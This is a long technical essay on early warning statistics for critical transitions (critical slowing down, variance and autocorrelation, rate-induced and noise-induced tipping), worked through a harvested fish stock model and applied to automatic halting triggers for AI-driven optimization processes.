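# Early warning indicators of critical transitions as triggers for halting AI-driven processes

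## Critical transitions and the parts of a halting trigger

A critical transition is an abrupt shift of a system into a different state after a small further change in conditions. For example, a shallow lake turns from clear to murky, or a fish stock crashes within a few years. The pressure behind the shift, such as nutrient runoff or fishing, may have grown slowly and evenly for a long time while the system hardly reacted. Easing the pressure afterwards often doesn't restore the old state.

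Ecologists and climate scientists have spent about twenty years looking for statistical signs that a critical transition is near, which they call early warning signals. A halting trigger would compute one of these statistics from monitoring data and stop an activity when it passes a set threshold. An automatic stop looks attractive where software runs the activity, because software can push harder and faster than a person would. It is much less clear whether the trigger would act in time without also causing needless stops every few months, and most of the evidence comes from lakes and fisheries rather than from software.

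### A harvested stock with two thresholds

A fish stock under harvest shows the mechanism with very little mathematics. Let x be the size of the stock and c the harvest pressure:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − c·x²/(x² + 1)

The left side is the rate at which the stock changes. The first term on the right is growth, which is roughly proportional to the stock when the stock is small, peaks at x = 5, and stops at x = 10, the most the environment can support. The second term is the catch. When fish are plentiful, the boats take nearly c, about as much as they can handle. The catch falls steeply only when fish are scarce, reaching half of c at x = 1. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues used this equation as an illustration in their 2009 review of the field, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, and credited it to May's *Thresholds and breakpoints in ecosystems with a multiplicity of stable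 states* (1977).

A stable state is a stock size at which growth and catch balance, and to which the stock returns after a small disturbance. At c = 2 there are two stable states, a healthy stock of 7.32 and a poor one of 0.68. Growth and catch also balance at a stock of exactly 2, but this balance is unstable, so a slightly larger stock grows to 7.32 and a slightly smaller one shrinks to 0.68. The same fishing pressure can therefore lead to either a healthy or a poor stock, depending on the stock's history.

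The pressure c now rises slowly, which makes it what ecologists call the driver. Solving the equation for several values of c gives the following results.

| Harvest pressure c | Healthy state | Dividing point | Poor state | Lasting catch, starting from a healthy stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.20 | none | none | 1.48 |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 1.96 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 3.69 | 0.46 | 2.43 |
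| 2.6 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 0.44 | 2.50 |
| 2.7 | none | none | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The healthy state shrinks gradually while the dividing point rises towards it. At c of about 2.60 they meet and both disappear, which mathematicians call a fold bifurcation. This value of c is the threshold, the point at which the present state stops being stable. Beyond it, the catch exceeds growth at every stock size down to the poor state. As the stock falls from 5 to 3, the decline accelerates because growth drops from 2.5 to 2.1 while the catch barely drops. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, simulated this model with small random disturbances and raised c evenly from 1 to about 2.68 over 1,000 time steps. The stock collapsed around step 970, shortly after c had passed the threshold.

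Suppose the managers see the crash and cut c back to 2.5, a level the stock had tolerated before. The stock barely recovers, settling at 0.46. At c = 2 it reaches 0.68, compared with 7.32 at the same pressure before the crash. The poor state disappears only when c falls below about 1.79, and the stock then climbs back to about 7.7. Hysteresis is this need to push the driver well below the original threshold before the old state returns. In the model, harvest pressure must fall by nearly a third to reverse a crash triggered by an increase of a fraction of a percent.

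### Collapses that do not reverse

A system with hysteresis can return to its old state if the driver is pushed back far enough beyond the level at which the system collapsed. In Lake Veluwe, a shallow Dutch lake, the underwater vegetation collapsed as phosphorus rose in the late 1960s and early 1970s. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) reports that the vegetation returned at substantially lower phosphorus levels than those at which it had disappeared. A collapse is irreversible if nobody can push the driver back far enough, or if the collapse removed something that the old state needed. The same review describes cloud forests, which are an example of the second case. The trees collect water by condensing it from passing clouds, so after felling the site may be too dry for trees to grow again, even if people strictly protect it.

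The best-known cases are in fisheries. Cod and other bottom-dwelling fish of the Northwest Atlantic collapsed in the 1990s, and Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard (2019), in *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, described few signs of recovery after decades of a fishing moratorium. In the running model a complete stop always restores the stock, but the real stocks did not recover this way, presumably because other species and the fish's own numbers and ages changed along with the catch.

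Earlier fishery collapses got ecologists thinking about critical transitions. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) examined records of sturgeon, herring and whitefish in the Great Lakes. Under intense fishing, catches stayed high for a long time, then the populations dropped suddenly. None showed signs of returning to its former level when fishing eased. Worsening water quality might explain this, but the herring declined in the early 1920s, before the lakes' major deterioration, so a shift between two states is the more likely explanation, at least for herring. Holling also drew a distinction that remains central to the field. Stability is how quickly a system returns to balance after a disturbance, while resilience is how much disturbance it can absorb and still keep its basic relationships. As c rises from 2 to 2.5, the harvested stock remains fairly large,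 but the drop it can survive shrinks from 5.3 to 2.2.

Resilience is hard to observe directly, so researchers looked for something observable that changes with it. Physicists already knew that some materials respond more and more slowly near a change of phase. In 1984 Wissel applied this idea, called critical slowing down, to populations near a threshold (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*). As late as 2001, Scheffer and his colleagues wrote that early warnings of catastrophic change were difficult to obtain. The 2009 review was much more hopeful, arguing that similar signals could precede transitions in systems as different as lakes, climates and brains. A literature search in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) found 887 publications from 2004 to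 early 2023. The same search terms returned 11 from 1960 to 2003, only one of which concerned bifurcations.

Declining ecosystems do not necessarily have thresholds. The German biodiversity research centre iDiv (2020) reported an analysis in which most ecosystem responses to human pressure were large, but thresholds were not easy to detect. A trigger that depends on a threshold does not protect against steady damage that never crosses one.

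### Software that raises the driver

An AI-driven process is software that keeps adjusting its actions to raise a measured objective. The clearest example is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many trials learns to choose the actions that earned more. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024), the program plays the role of a fishery manager, setting a quota each year from partial information about the stock.

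If such a program has the lasting catch as its objective and raises c in small steps on a live stock, its reward rises at every step from 1.5 to 2.6 in the table above, so the reward data give it no reason to stop. At c = 2.6, about 0.004 below the threshold, the lasting catch reaches 2.50, the most the model allows. One more step, to 2.7, reduces it to 0.40. The margin is this narrow because the model assumes that boats catch nearly as much from a middling stock as from a full one, and the margin would be wider in a fishery whose catch fell in proportion to the stock. But real fisheries have shown a similar pattern. In several of the Great Lakes cases that Holling collected, catches were particularly high just before they dropped.

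Human fleets managed that without software, but software can quicken the pace. A fisheries ministry revises a quota perhaps once a year, after a survey and debate. A program can revise its actions whenever new data arrive, and it won't pause unless someone has designed it to. Several programs can also push the same driver together. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that only a small fraction of the models then available sustained the resource. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a later variant in which the agents can write and vote on their own fishing rules, including penalties for excessive catches.

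Optimizing software does not always wreck what it manages. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained a program to set quotas in a simple simulated fishery that had no critical transition. The program earned about as much as the mathematically optimal policy and kept the stock slightly larger. They then trained a program on an ecosystem that collapses when an environmental pressure reaches about 0.215 and recovers only once the pressure falls below 0.165. The program could spend money to hold the pressure down. It prevented collapse in most of 100 simulated runs, rescued most of those that did collapse, and gave up on three.

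Two features of that set-up explain much of the result. The reward counted the value of a healthy ecosystem in every year, and the simulator included the collapse, so the program could encounter it many times in training without harming anyone. The case for an outside trigger is strongest when the objective leaves out the harm or when the first collapse the program encounters is a real one.

### The warning-and-halt loop

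A trigger works only as part of a loop, and the loop can break at any of its parts.

| Part | In the fishery | One way it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Software adjusts c to raise the catch | It moves faster than anyone reviews it |
| Harm | The stock loses resilience, then collapses | The catch looks fine until the end |
| Measurement | Surveys estimate x | They come too rarely or with large errors |
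| Indicator | Staff compute a statistic from the surveys, such as the variance | Weather moves the statistic instead |
| Alarm | The statistic passes a preset value | A badly chosen value gives constant alarms, or none |
| Halt | A rule cuts c | Boats already at sea go on fishing |
| Response of the system | The stock recovers, and new surveys show it | The stock has already dropped too far |

The trigger itself is the rule that specifies which action follows which alarm. That action has to lower the driver, c. Switching off the program that sets the quota leaves the last quota in force, so c does not change. The software is also only one of the things that control c.

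Holding the driver at its current level may not be enough either. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared their trained program with a simple policy that exactly offset any further deterioration of the environment. That policy kept the ecosystem close to its threshold, and random disturbances eventually pushed most of the simulated runs across it. A halt near a threshold therefore has to reduce the pressure on the system, because only stopping the increase leaves it exposed to further disturbances.

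### What a usable trigger needs

A halting trigger requires four conditions to hold together. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first three for ecological monitoring, and they apply to halting triggers with little change.

The system must be able to produce the signal, a condition Proverbio and colleagues call dynamical plausibility. The harvested stock meets it because a slow rise in c reduces the stock's resilience before the collapse. If a new disease killed the stock in a season instead, statistics on earlier surveys would give no warning. Someone has to judge this from the system's mechanism before looking at any data. Proverbio and colleagues note that several widely accepted ecological and climatic shifts may not have been critical transitions, which would help explain why the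 indicators did poorly on them.

The signal must also be detectable in the data. This depends on how often, how long and how precisely people measure, and on whether the measured variable tracks the one that matters. For example, monthly catch reports reflect fishing effort as much as fish abundance.

The signal must also distinguish systems that are approaching a transition from those that are not. An indicator that rises before every collapse is of little use if it rises nearly as often in systems that never collapse, and promising signals often fail this test. In a study of honey bee colonies, Proverbio and colleagues found the expected trends in hive temperature, but those trends did little to distinguish the colonies that later collapsed from the ones that survived. For a trigger, the relevant figure is the false alarm rate, the share of monitoring periods with no approaching transition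 in which an alarm sounds anyway. Each false alarm halts a process that was doing no harm, and after enough of them, people will start to override the alarms.

Finally, the signal must leave time to act. Proverbio and colleagues count timeliness as part of predictive utility, but there is good reason to treat it separately for a halting trigger, because stopping also takes time. Lead time runs from the alarm to the last moment when action can still prevent the transition. Stopping time runs from the alarm until the pressure on the system has fallen. The trigger works only if the lead time is longer than the stopping time, and where damage shows late, much of the time available to act may have passed before any measurement changes.

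In the harvested stock example, the longer the delay, the more c has to be cut. Suppose c has reached 2.7 and the stock has begun to decline. While x is still above 3.69, cutting c to 2.5 is enough to bring back a healthy stock. At x = 3, c must fall below about 2.33, and at x = 2, below 2.0. Once x is below about 1.1, c must fall below 1.79.

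## How slowing recovery appears in monitoring data

As harvest pressure rises towards the threshold, the stock takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Weather, disease and uneven breeding disturb the stock all the time, so nobody has to do it on purpose to detect the slowdown. In an ordinary series of surveys, slower recovery makes each survey resemble the previous one more closely and the stock wander further from its average.

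### From recovery rate to variance

Call growth minus catch the net growth. As the stock gets larger, net growth falls through zero at the healthy state. Close to that point it is nearly a straight line, and the slope of that line, λ, sets the speed of the return. If y is the distance from the healthy state, then

dy/dt = λy, and so y(t) = y(0)·exp(λt)

Since λ is negative, the distance shrinks by the same fraction in every unit of time. In the harvest model

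λ = 1 − x/5 − 2cx/(x² + 1)²

where x is the healthy stock. Net growth is positive between the dividing point and the healthy state, and this hump gets lower and narrower as c rises. At the threshold only its peak still touches zero, and the slope at a peak is zero. The pull back towards the healthy state therefore fades away just as that state disappears.

The next step is to add random disturbances of strength σ, each independent of the last. If surveys are Δt apart, a fraction exp(λΔt) of any deviation remains at the next survey. This fraction is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. The disturbances add variance at a rate of σ² per unit of time, and recovery removes it at 2|λ| times the current variance, so the two balance when the variance equals σ²/(2|λ|). The autocorrelation and the variance both rise as λ approaches zero.

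With surveys one time unit apart, the harvest model gives these values:

| Harvest pressure c | Healthy stock | λ | Time for a disturbance to halve | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, relative to c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.89 | −0.78 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | −0.47 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | −0.19 | 3.6 | 0.83 | 4.1 |
| 2.6 | 5.00 | −0.04 | 18 | 0.96 | 20 |

The stock falls by less than half, to the level at which its natural growth is highest, so a manager might not find the decline worrying. The variance grows twentyfold, but more than four-fifths of that rise comes between c = 2.5 and c = 2.6. At c = 2.5, the variance has only quadrupled, although the driver has covered about 94 percent of the distance from 1 to the threshold at 2.604.

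Much of that final rise may never appear in real data. The formula holds only when deviations are small compared with the distance to the dividing point, and near the threshold they are not. With σ = 0.05, the standard deviation at c = 2.6 is 0.18, and the dividing point is only 0.44 below the healthy state. Over a long enough period, random fluctuations alone will push the stock below the dividing point.

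Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, give the same derivation and list the conditions it requires. The system must drift slowly towards a threshold at which a stable state loses its stability, and the disturbances must be small and simple. The data must be frequent and accurate enough to estimate λ. The driver must keep moving steadily in one direction, and the system must be close enough to the threshold for the standard formulas to apply. Some collapses don't meet the first condition and happen without any slowing.

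### When the surveys measure something else as well

Random survey error can mask slowing recovery because it stays the same as c rises. Suppose each survey of the stock is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, again with σ = 0.05. At c = 1, these errors account for most of the measured variance. By c = 2.5, the true variance has quadrupled, but the measured variance has risen by only 42 percent, and the measured autocorrelation is 0.33 instead of 0.83.

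The survey errors would delay a trigger considerably. With perfect surveys, an alarm set at 50 percent above the starting variance would sound when c reached about 1.88, a little over halfway to the threshold. With the errors, it would sound at about 2.52, with 5 percent of the distance to the threshold left.

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) analyses the general case, in which the measured variable mixes the part of the system that is losing stability with another part that only fluctuates. Both indicators still rise eventually, but when the unrelated fluctuations were ten times as strong as the relevant ones, the rise became detectable only very near the threshold. Treating the mixture as a clean measurement would also make the threshold seem farther away than it was.

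In systems with inertia, which keep moving for a while after a push, the variance of the position grows without limit near the threshold, while the variance of the speed stays constant. A team that monitors only how fast such a system is changing could miss the signal, even with perfect instruments.

### The sliding window

The table above gives the variance at fixed values of c. In a real record c changes throughout, so analysts compute the indicator over a window of recent data and move the window forward. Dakos and colleagues demonstrated the procedure in their 2012 methods guide, using the simulated stock that collapsed around step 970.

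They kept the data up to the collapse and subtracted a smoothed version of the series so that the stock's slow decline would not count as fluctuation. They then computed each indicator over a sliding window of 485 steps, half the record. They measured the trend with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of time points in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A tau of 1 means an unbroken rise, and 0 means no trend. The autocorrelation reached 0.94.

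A trend can also arise by chance. To test for this, Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial records with the same short-term correlations as the original but no approaching transition, and computed tau for each. Hardly any had a trend in autocorrelation as strong as the original's (P ≤ 0.001). The trend in standard deviation was less convincing (P = 0.073), even though the simulated stock was about to collapse.

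Window length matters for a trigger because a long window averages in old data from when the system was safer, while a short one gives a noisier estimate. If c rises at the speed used in that simulation and σ stays constant, a 485-step window ending at c = 2.5 gives a variance about 2.0 times its value at c = 1, while the current variance is 4.1 times that value. At c = 2.6, the window gives 2.7 times and the current figure is 20 times. A 100-step window would give about 5.5 times at that point. However, successive surveys are correlated, and at an autocorrelation of 0.83, 100 of them estimate the variance about as precisely as 19 independent surveys would. The estimate is then typically off by about a third, compared with about 15 percent for the 485-step window.

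The width of the smoothing filter also affects the indicators. A filter that is too narrow follows the fluctuations and removes them along with the trend. When Dakos and colleagues tried many combinations of window and filter, narrow filters sometimes produced a negative trend in standard deviation, while autocorrelation rose in every combination. A filter that is too wide leaves part of the stock's decline in the data, where it is counted as variance. Live monitoring adds a difficulty because a smoother normally uses data on both sides of each point, and the newest point has data on only one side.

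Longer intervals between surveys also delay the signal. In the harvest model, surveying every five time units instead of every one gives an autocorrelation of 0.02 at c = 1, 0.38 at c = 2.5 and 0.83 at c = 2.6. Dakos and colleagues advise sampling at intervals shorter than the system's slowest recovery time, but they point out that many monitoring programmes do the reverse and space their samples to avoid autocorrelation. Filling gaps in the data by interpolation can also create correlations that were never in the system.

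### Other indicators and what they need

Variance and autocorrelation are popular because they need only one series of numbers. The alternatives ask for more, or for something different.

| Indicator | Expected change near the threshold | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Return time | Longer recovery after a disturbance | A distinct disturbance and a known normal state |
| Spectral ratio | Slow fluctuations grow relative to fast ones | A long, evenly spaced record |
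| Skewness | Values stretch towards the other state | Disturbances that reach close to the dividing point |
| Flickering | Brief visits to the other state | Strong disturbances, and a system that can still come back |
| Spatial variance and correlation | Neighbouring sites become more alike, with larger swings across the area | Measurements at many sites at once |

Return time is the most direct measure of slowing recovery, but Dakos and colleagues note in their 2024 review that real systems seldom have a clean disturbance and a clear normal state. The spectral ratio detects the same slowing as autocorrelation but uses more of the record.

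Skewness changes for a different reason. When a bad year pushes a stock down near the dividing point, the stock lingers there because net growth is small, and the distribution of survey values develops a longer tail on that side. In the 2012 simulation, skewness moved in the expected direction but unevenly, and the artificial records often showed an equally strong trend.

Flickering occurs when disturbances are strong enough to push the system temporarily into the other state. For their flickering example, Dakos and colleagues made the noise five times stronger and raised c ten times more slowly. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 of 10,000, then fell because the stock was by then spending most of its time in the poor state. Someone reading a monitoring chart could mistake that fall for a recovery.

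Flickering is also hard to distinguish from a temporary rise in noise using simple statistics. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) trained a neural network on 4,000 simulated series, half of them flickering. They tested it on six other simulated systems, against control records in which the noise grew and then faded while the driver stayed constant. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen flickering record above a randomly chosen control. Variance scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, in most of the systems, and the network scored much higher in all six. On real data, the network detected the flickering in three records and missed it in two.

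Flickering is a late signal for a halting trigger because the system has already been in the bad state, if only briefly. If the harm is irreversible, the first visit may already have caused it.

Spatial indicators look more promising where the data exist, because measurements from many sites can partly make up for a short record. Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), in *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems*, trained neural networks on spatial or temporal statistics alone and found that the spatial statistics provided at least as much warning information.

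### Estimating the distance to the threshold

A manager can't tell from a rising indicator how much further c can go, but can in principle estimate this from the recovery rate. Near a fold bifurcation, the kind of threshold in the harvest model, λ shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance, so λ² falls in a straight line as the driver rises. Extending a straight line through the values of λ at c = 1 and c = 2 in the table above puts the threshold at c = 3.54, far beyond its true value of 2.604. Doing the same with λ² gives 2.58.

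That accuracy depends on knowing λ exactly, and on a model that follows the square-root rule over nearly the whole range. Other systems may follow it only at the end of that range. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that most early warning methods apply only near the tipping point. Du Plessis and colleagues add that the extrapolation fails if the driver speeds up or turns back, or if a different part of the system becomes the slowest to recover. Speeding up or turning back is a real concern when software sets the driver.

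TIPMOC, described in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026), tries to estimate the threshold from variance alone. As the driver rises, the method fits the variance with both a straight line and a curve that goes to infinity at some future value of the driver. That value is the estimated threshold. The method raises an alarm when the curve fits clearly better than the line at three successive values of the driver.

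Masuda tested TIPMOC on 100 simulated runs of the same harvest model. It detected the approaching collapse in 99 of them, and its estimates of the threshold averaged 2.548, with a standard deviation of 0.085. It raised no alarm in 100 runs of a version of the model without a threshold, or in 100 runs of a process whose variance grew linearly. Kendall's tau was higher for that harmless process (0.87) than for the collapsing stock (0.68).

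These are good results, and the average estimate errs in the safer direction, below the threshold. A single estimate is less reassuring, since one standard deviation above the average is 2.633, which is past the threshold. Early alarms also tended to underestimate the threshold, so the estimates were least accurate when the warning came furthest ahead of the transition. When Masuda tested another model with time-correlated noise and unevenly spaced driver values, TIPMOC still detected 99 percent of the transitions, but its threshold estimates became nearly useless.

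The method also needs a lot of data. Each run included 100 measurements at each of up to 50 values of the driver, and the system had time to settle at every value. A software process that logs its state every second might supply that much data, but an annual fish survey could not. Masuda did not try TIPMOC on field data, reasoning that experiments have so far given little evidence that variance shoots up in this way near real tipping points.

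### Detectors trained on simulated systems

Researchers can train a neural network on many simulated systems to find the patterns that precede a transition, instead of choosing a statistic themselves. Bury and colleagues, who made this approach well known in 2021, generated random pairs of equations, pushed each towards a threshold, and trained a network to classify the resulting series as approaching one of three kinds of bifurcation or none. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to systems that change in discrete steps, as many animal populations do from one breeding season to the next.

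EWSNet, the network in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (2022), classified six of eight climate records correctly, but its developers say that it is not a universal indicator. In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) gave their network the histories of both the system and its driver so that it could predict where the threshold lies.

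*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes TipPFN, a detector trained on about 3.7 million simulated tasks to estimate a system's remaining distance to the threshold, from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the threshold). A user can also give it a few earlier records from the same system, with their distances marked, and it adapts without retraining. Many of the control records in the simulated tests came from systems that moved towards the threshold but stopped short. A halting trigger needs to distinguish these systems from ones that go on to cross the threshold.

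With two example records, TipPFN had by far the best average in the main test, but the simulated data included extra variables that responded partly to the driver and to the true distance. In many cases, a simple regression on those variables could recover the distance almost completely. Sevinchan and colleagues reported this and reran the simulated tests with that information removed. The AUC scores were as follows:

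| Test | TipPFN with two examples | Bury's 2021 network | Trend in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest model, with hints | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Harvest model, without hints | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Average of all 15 test sets, with hints | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Average of all 15 test sets, without hints | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Real data: water flea extinctions | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Real data: combustion chamber | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
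| Real data: epileptic seizures | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Only TipPFN could use the hints, and most of its lead disappeared without them. The comparison is slightly unfair to TipPFN, because it had learned to rely on the hints during training and because some of the control records in the second test were harder. Even so, a plain trend in variance beat TipPFN, a network with 210 million parameters, on the harvest model. The variance trend used a longer window in the second test, 128 steps instead of 64.

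The hints contained information about both the level of the driver and the threshold. Operators of an automated process usually know what level they have set, so a halting trigger could legitimately supply that part. But knowing that c is 2.4 doesn't tell them that the threshold is 2.604. To learn the threshold, TipPFN needs example records from the same system, preferably including some that ended in collapse. In the water flea result, the score was 0.50 without any example records and 0.83 with two. If nobody has yet seen a system collapse, it has no records of collapse to use as examples, although a good simulation of it might provide substitutes.

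Sevinchan and colleagues also ran TipPFN without examples on several real records that ended in a transition. In data from the 1996 blackout in western North America, it indicated instability two minutes before the failure became apparent. It also estimated when a laboratory population of cyanobacteria would collapse to within about a week. These cases cannot show how often the method would raise an alarm when no transition was coming. Du Plessis and colleagues describe false positives on unfamiliar systems as a continuing weakness of learned detectors in general. They also question what a predicted transition probability of 1 means while the driver could still be reversed, which is what a halt is meant to do.

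## Collapses that slowing recovery does not announce

All of these indicators work only if recovery slows before the collapse. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguished three ways a system can leave its state. Its driver can cross a threshold, random fluctuations can push the system out, or the driver can change faster than the system can follow. Only the first requires a loss of stability. Later work added a fourth way, a single large shock.

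### Random fluctuations and shocks

Suppose the managers hold harvest pressure at c = 2.5, below the threshold, and the random disturbances have strength σ = 0.3. The stock averages about 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it collapses if a run of bad years takes it below the dividing point at 3.69. The average time to collapse is proportional to exp(2B/σ²), where the barrier B is the area under the net growth curve between the dividing point and the healthy state. Here B is 0.143 and the average time to collapse is about 800 time units. At σ = 0.2 it would be over 40,000.

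Because c stays constant, the variance and autocorrelation have no trend before the collapse. An operator who knows B and σ can estimate the risk per year but not the date.

The risk of collapse also rises faster than the indicators suggest. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) shows that near a fold, the recovery rate shrinks with the square root of the distance to the fold, while the barrier to collapse shrinks with that distance to the power 3/2. In the harvest model, the recovery rate falls by a factor of 2.5 between c = 2 and c = 2.5, and the barrier falls by a factor of 14.

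The Dansgaard–Oeschger events, a series of abrupt warmings during the last ice age, may be a real example. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) cites an earlier analysis that found no rise in variance before the events and concluded that noise had caused them. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a missing signal can have other causes.

A shock can cause in one step the collapse that a run of bad years causes gradually. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite coral bleaching after a single heat event and forest loss after a megafire. If a disease kills 40 percent of the harvested stock at c = 2, the remaining 4.4 is well above the dividing point and the stock recovers. At c = 2.5 the same disease leaves 3.5, and the stock collapses. Indicators might at least have shown that the stock had become more vulnerable. Software can also cause a shock,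 for instance by setting one enormous quota. A limit on the size of any single action would guard against that better than an indicator.

### A driver that moves too fast

In a rate-induced transition, every value of the driver along the way would be safe if the driver stayed there. The simplest example, from Ashwin and colleagues, is

dx/dt = (x + p)² − 1, with the driver p rising at a constant rate r

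For any fixed p, the system has a stable state at x = −p − 1 and a dividing point at x = −p + 1. As p rises, both move down together, staying 2 apart, and the recovery rate at the stable state does not change. But x lags behind the stable state, which brings it closer to the dividing point. Between the two, x moves back toward the stable state fastest at the midpoint, at 1 per time unit. If p rises at a rate r above 1, the stable state recedes faster than x can follow, and x eventually crosses the dividing point.

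At r = 0.9, x settles 0.68 behind the stable state. At r = 1.1, it crosses the dividing point after 8 time units. Freezing p before then returns x to the stable state. Stopping the increase is enough to prevent this kind of transition, whereas a halt near an ordinary threshold has to reduce the driver.

The threshold between a safe rate of change and a dangerous one can be sharp. In a simple climate model, Ashwin and colleagues changed the planet's reflectivity between the same two end points at different speeds. The temperature returned to its stable state at 0.18 per year but ran away at 0.19. Ritchie and Sieber describe another example, a model of peat soil called the "compost bomb". The soil has a stable state at every fixed air temperature, but if the air warms too quickly, the soil heats up and releases a burst of carbon.

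The harvest model cannot collapse this way if c rises but stays below the threshold. The healthy stock level falls as c rises, so a stock that lags behind is above that level, on the side away from the dividing point. Whether a fast change is dangerous therefore depends on which way the stable state moves.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes's claim that rate-induced transitions produce no slowing signal is slightly too strong. If r rises slowly towards 1 in the equation above, disturbances around the lagging path fade more slowly, and the usual indicators should rise. Ritchie and Sieber studied a harder case, in which p rises by 3 and then stops, with most of the rise inside two time units. They set the peak speed slightly below the critical value and added noise, so that some runs escaped. Autocorrelation had only begun to rise when p was moving fastest, and variance rose later. Both increased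 before the most likely moment of escape, which came about 1.5 time units after the peak speed. However, they calculated both indicators from the distribution of all possible runs at each instant, whereas an operator with a single record would have to fill a window of data before calculating either.

A rise in variance or autocorrelation would not show that a system is about to tip. Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, found that both measures rose in simulated runs that did not tip as well as in runs that did. An indicator that also uses the driver's history did better. It fits a simplified model to the system and driver together and measures the model's error, which grows when the system falls behind the driver. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*,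 instead calculate how far the system is from the boundary between tipping and not tipping. This requires a good model and the future path of the driver. The operator of an automated process may know that path if the software plans its actions in advance, but a good model is harder to obtain.

### Comparing the time scales

A system can also cross an ordinary threshold too quickly for the indicators to give warning. They work only if the driver takes much longer to reach the threshold than the indicator takes to fill its window, and the window is much longer than the system's recovery time. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations per window for variance or autocorrelation.

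In the harvest model at c = 2, the recovery time 1/|λ| is 2.1 time units. With one survey per time unit, a window of 50 surveys lasts 50 time units. The slowest speed below comes from the 2012 simulation by Dakos and colleagues.

| Rise in c per time unit | Time from c = 2 to the threshold | In windows | In recovery times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00168 | 360 | 7 | 170 |
| 0.0168 | 36 | 0.7 | 17 |
| 0.168 | 3.6 | 0.07 | 1.7 |

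If c rises ten times as fast as it originally did, it reaches the threshold before a single window has filled. At a hundred times the original speed, the stock lags behind c and is still at 6.6 when c crosses the threshold, compared with about 4.8 if c had risen very slowly. Even a perfect survey would therefore be reassuring.

The lag leaves some time to act. If c stops at 2.7, the stock takes about 20 more time units to fall below 3.69. Until then, cutting c to 2.5 still prevents the collapse. Ritchie and colleagues call such a brief crossing an overshoot of the threshold, and how long it can safely last depends on how far the driver has gone past the threshold.

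Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, tested how the speed of a change affects its warning signs, using a one-metre air duct containing an electrically heated wire mesh. When they raised the power very slowly, the air began to oscillate violently at about 600 watts. When they raised the voltage steadily, autocorrelation gave a warning well before the oscillations, but variance rose only around the time the oscillations began. Faster ramps shortened the warning time, and Pavithran and Sujith concluded that at very fast rates it might be too short for any control action.

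Faster ramps also delayed the oscillations. At 120 millivolts per second, they started about 470 watts past the slow-ramp threshold. In the fastest runs, they started only after the power had stopped rising. A halt that only held the heater at its latest setting would have come too late to prevent them, even though the air was still quiet.

Slow systems can also collapse before slowing recovery is detectable. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), a study of the ocean currents that carry warm water north, estimates that at one stage of the approach to the threshold, detecting a rise in autocorrelation takes a window of about 75 years. Closer to the threshold, the average wait for a random jump into the collapsed state becomes shorter than the detection window.

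### When one collapse triggers another

A driver that has been steady for years can start changing quickly when another system collapses. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) simulated a slow upstream system whose state sets the driver of a downstream system that runs 20 times faster. They estimated each system's recovery rate from its fluctuations, extrapolated the trend, and tested how well this predicted tipping within a fixed time.

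When the downstream system's driver changed steadily with the upstream system's state, the method had some skill at predicting the downstream collapse, though less than for the upstream one. When the connection acted only while the upstream system was partway through its own transition, predictions of the downstream collapse were no better than random guesses. In that case, the downstream driver barely changes until the upstream system starts to tip, so the downstream recovery rate has no trend to detect before then. Any warning has to come during the upstream collapse, and the downstream system can tip before that collapse is over.

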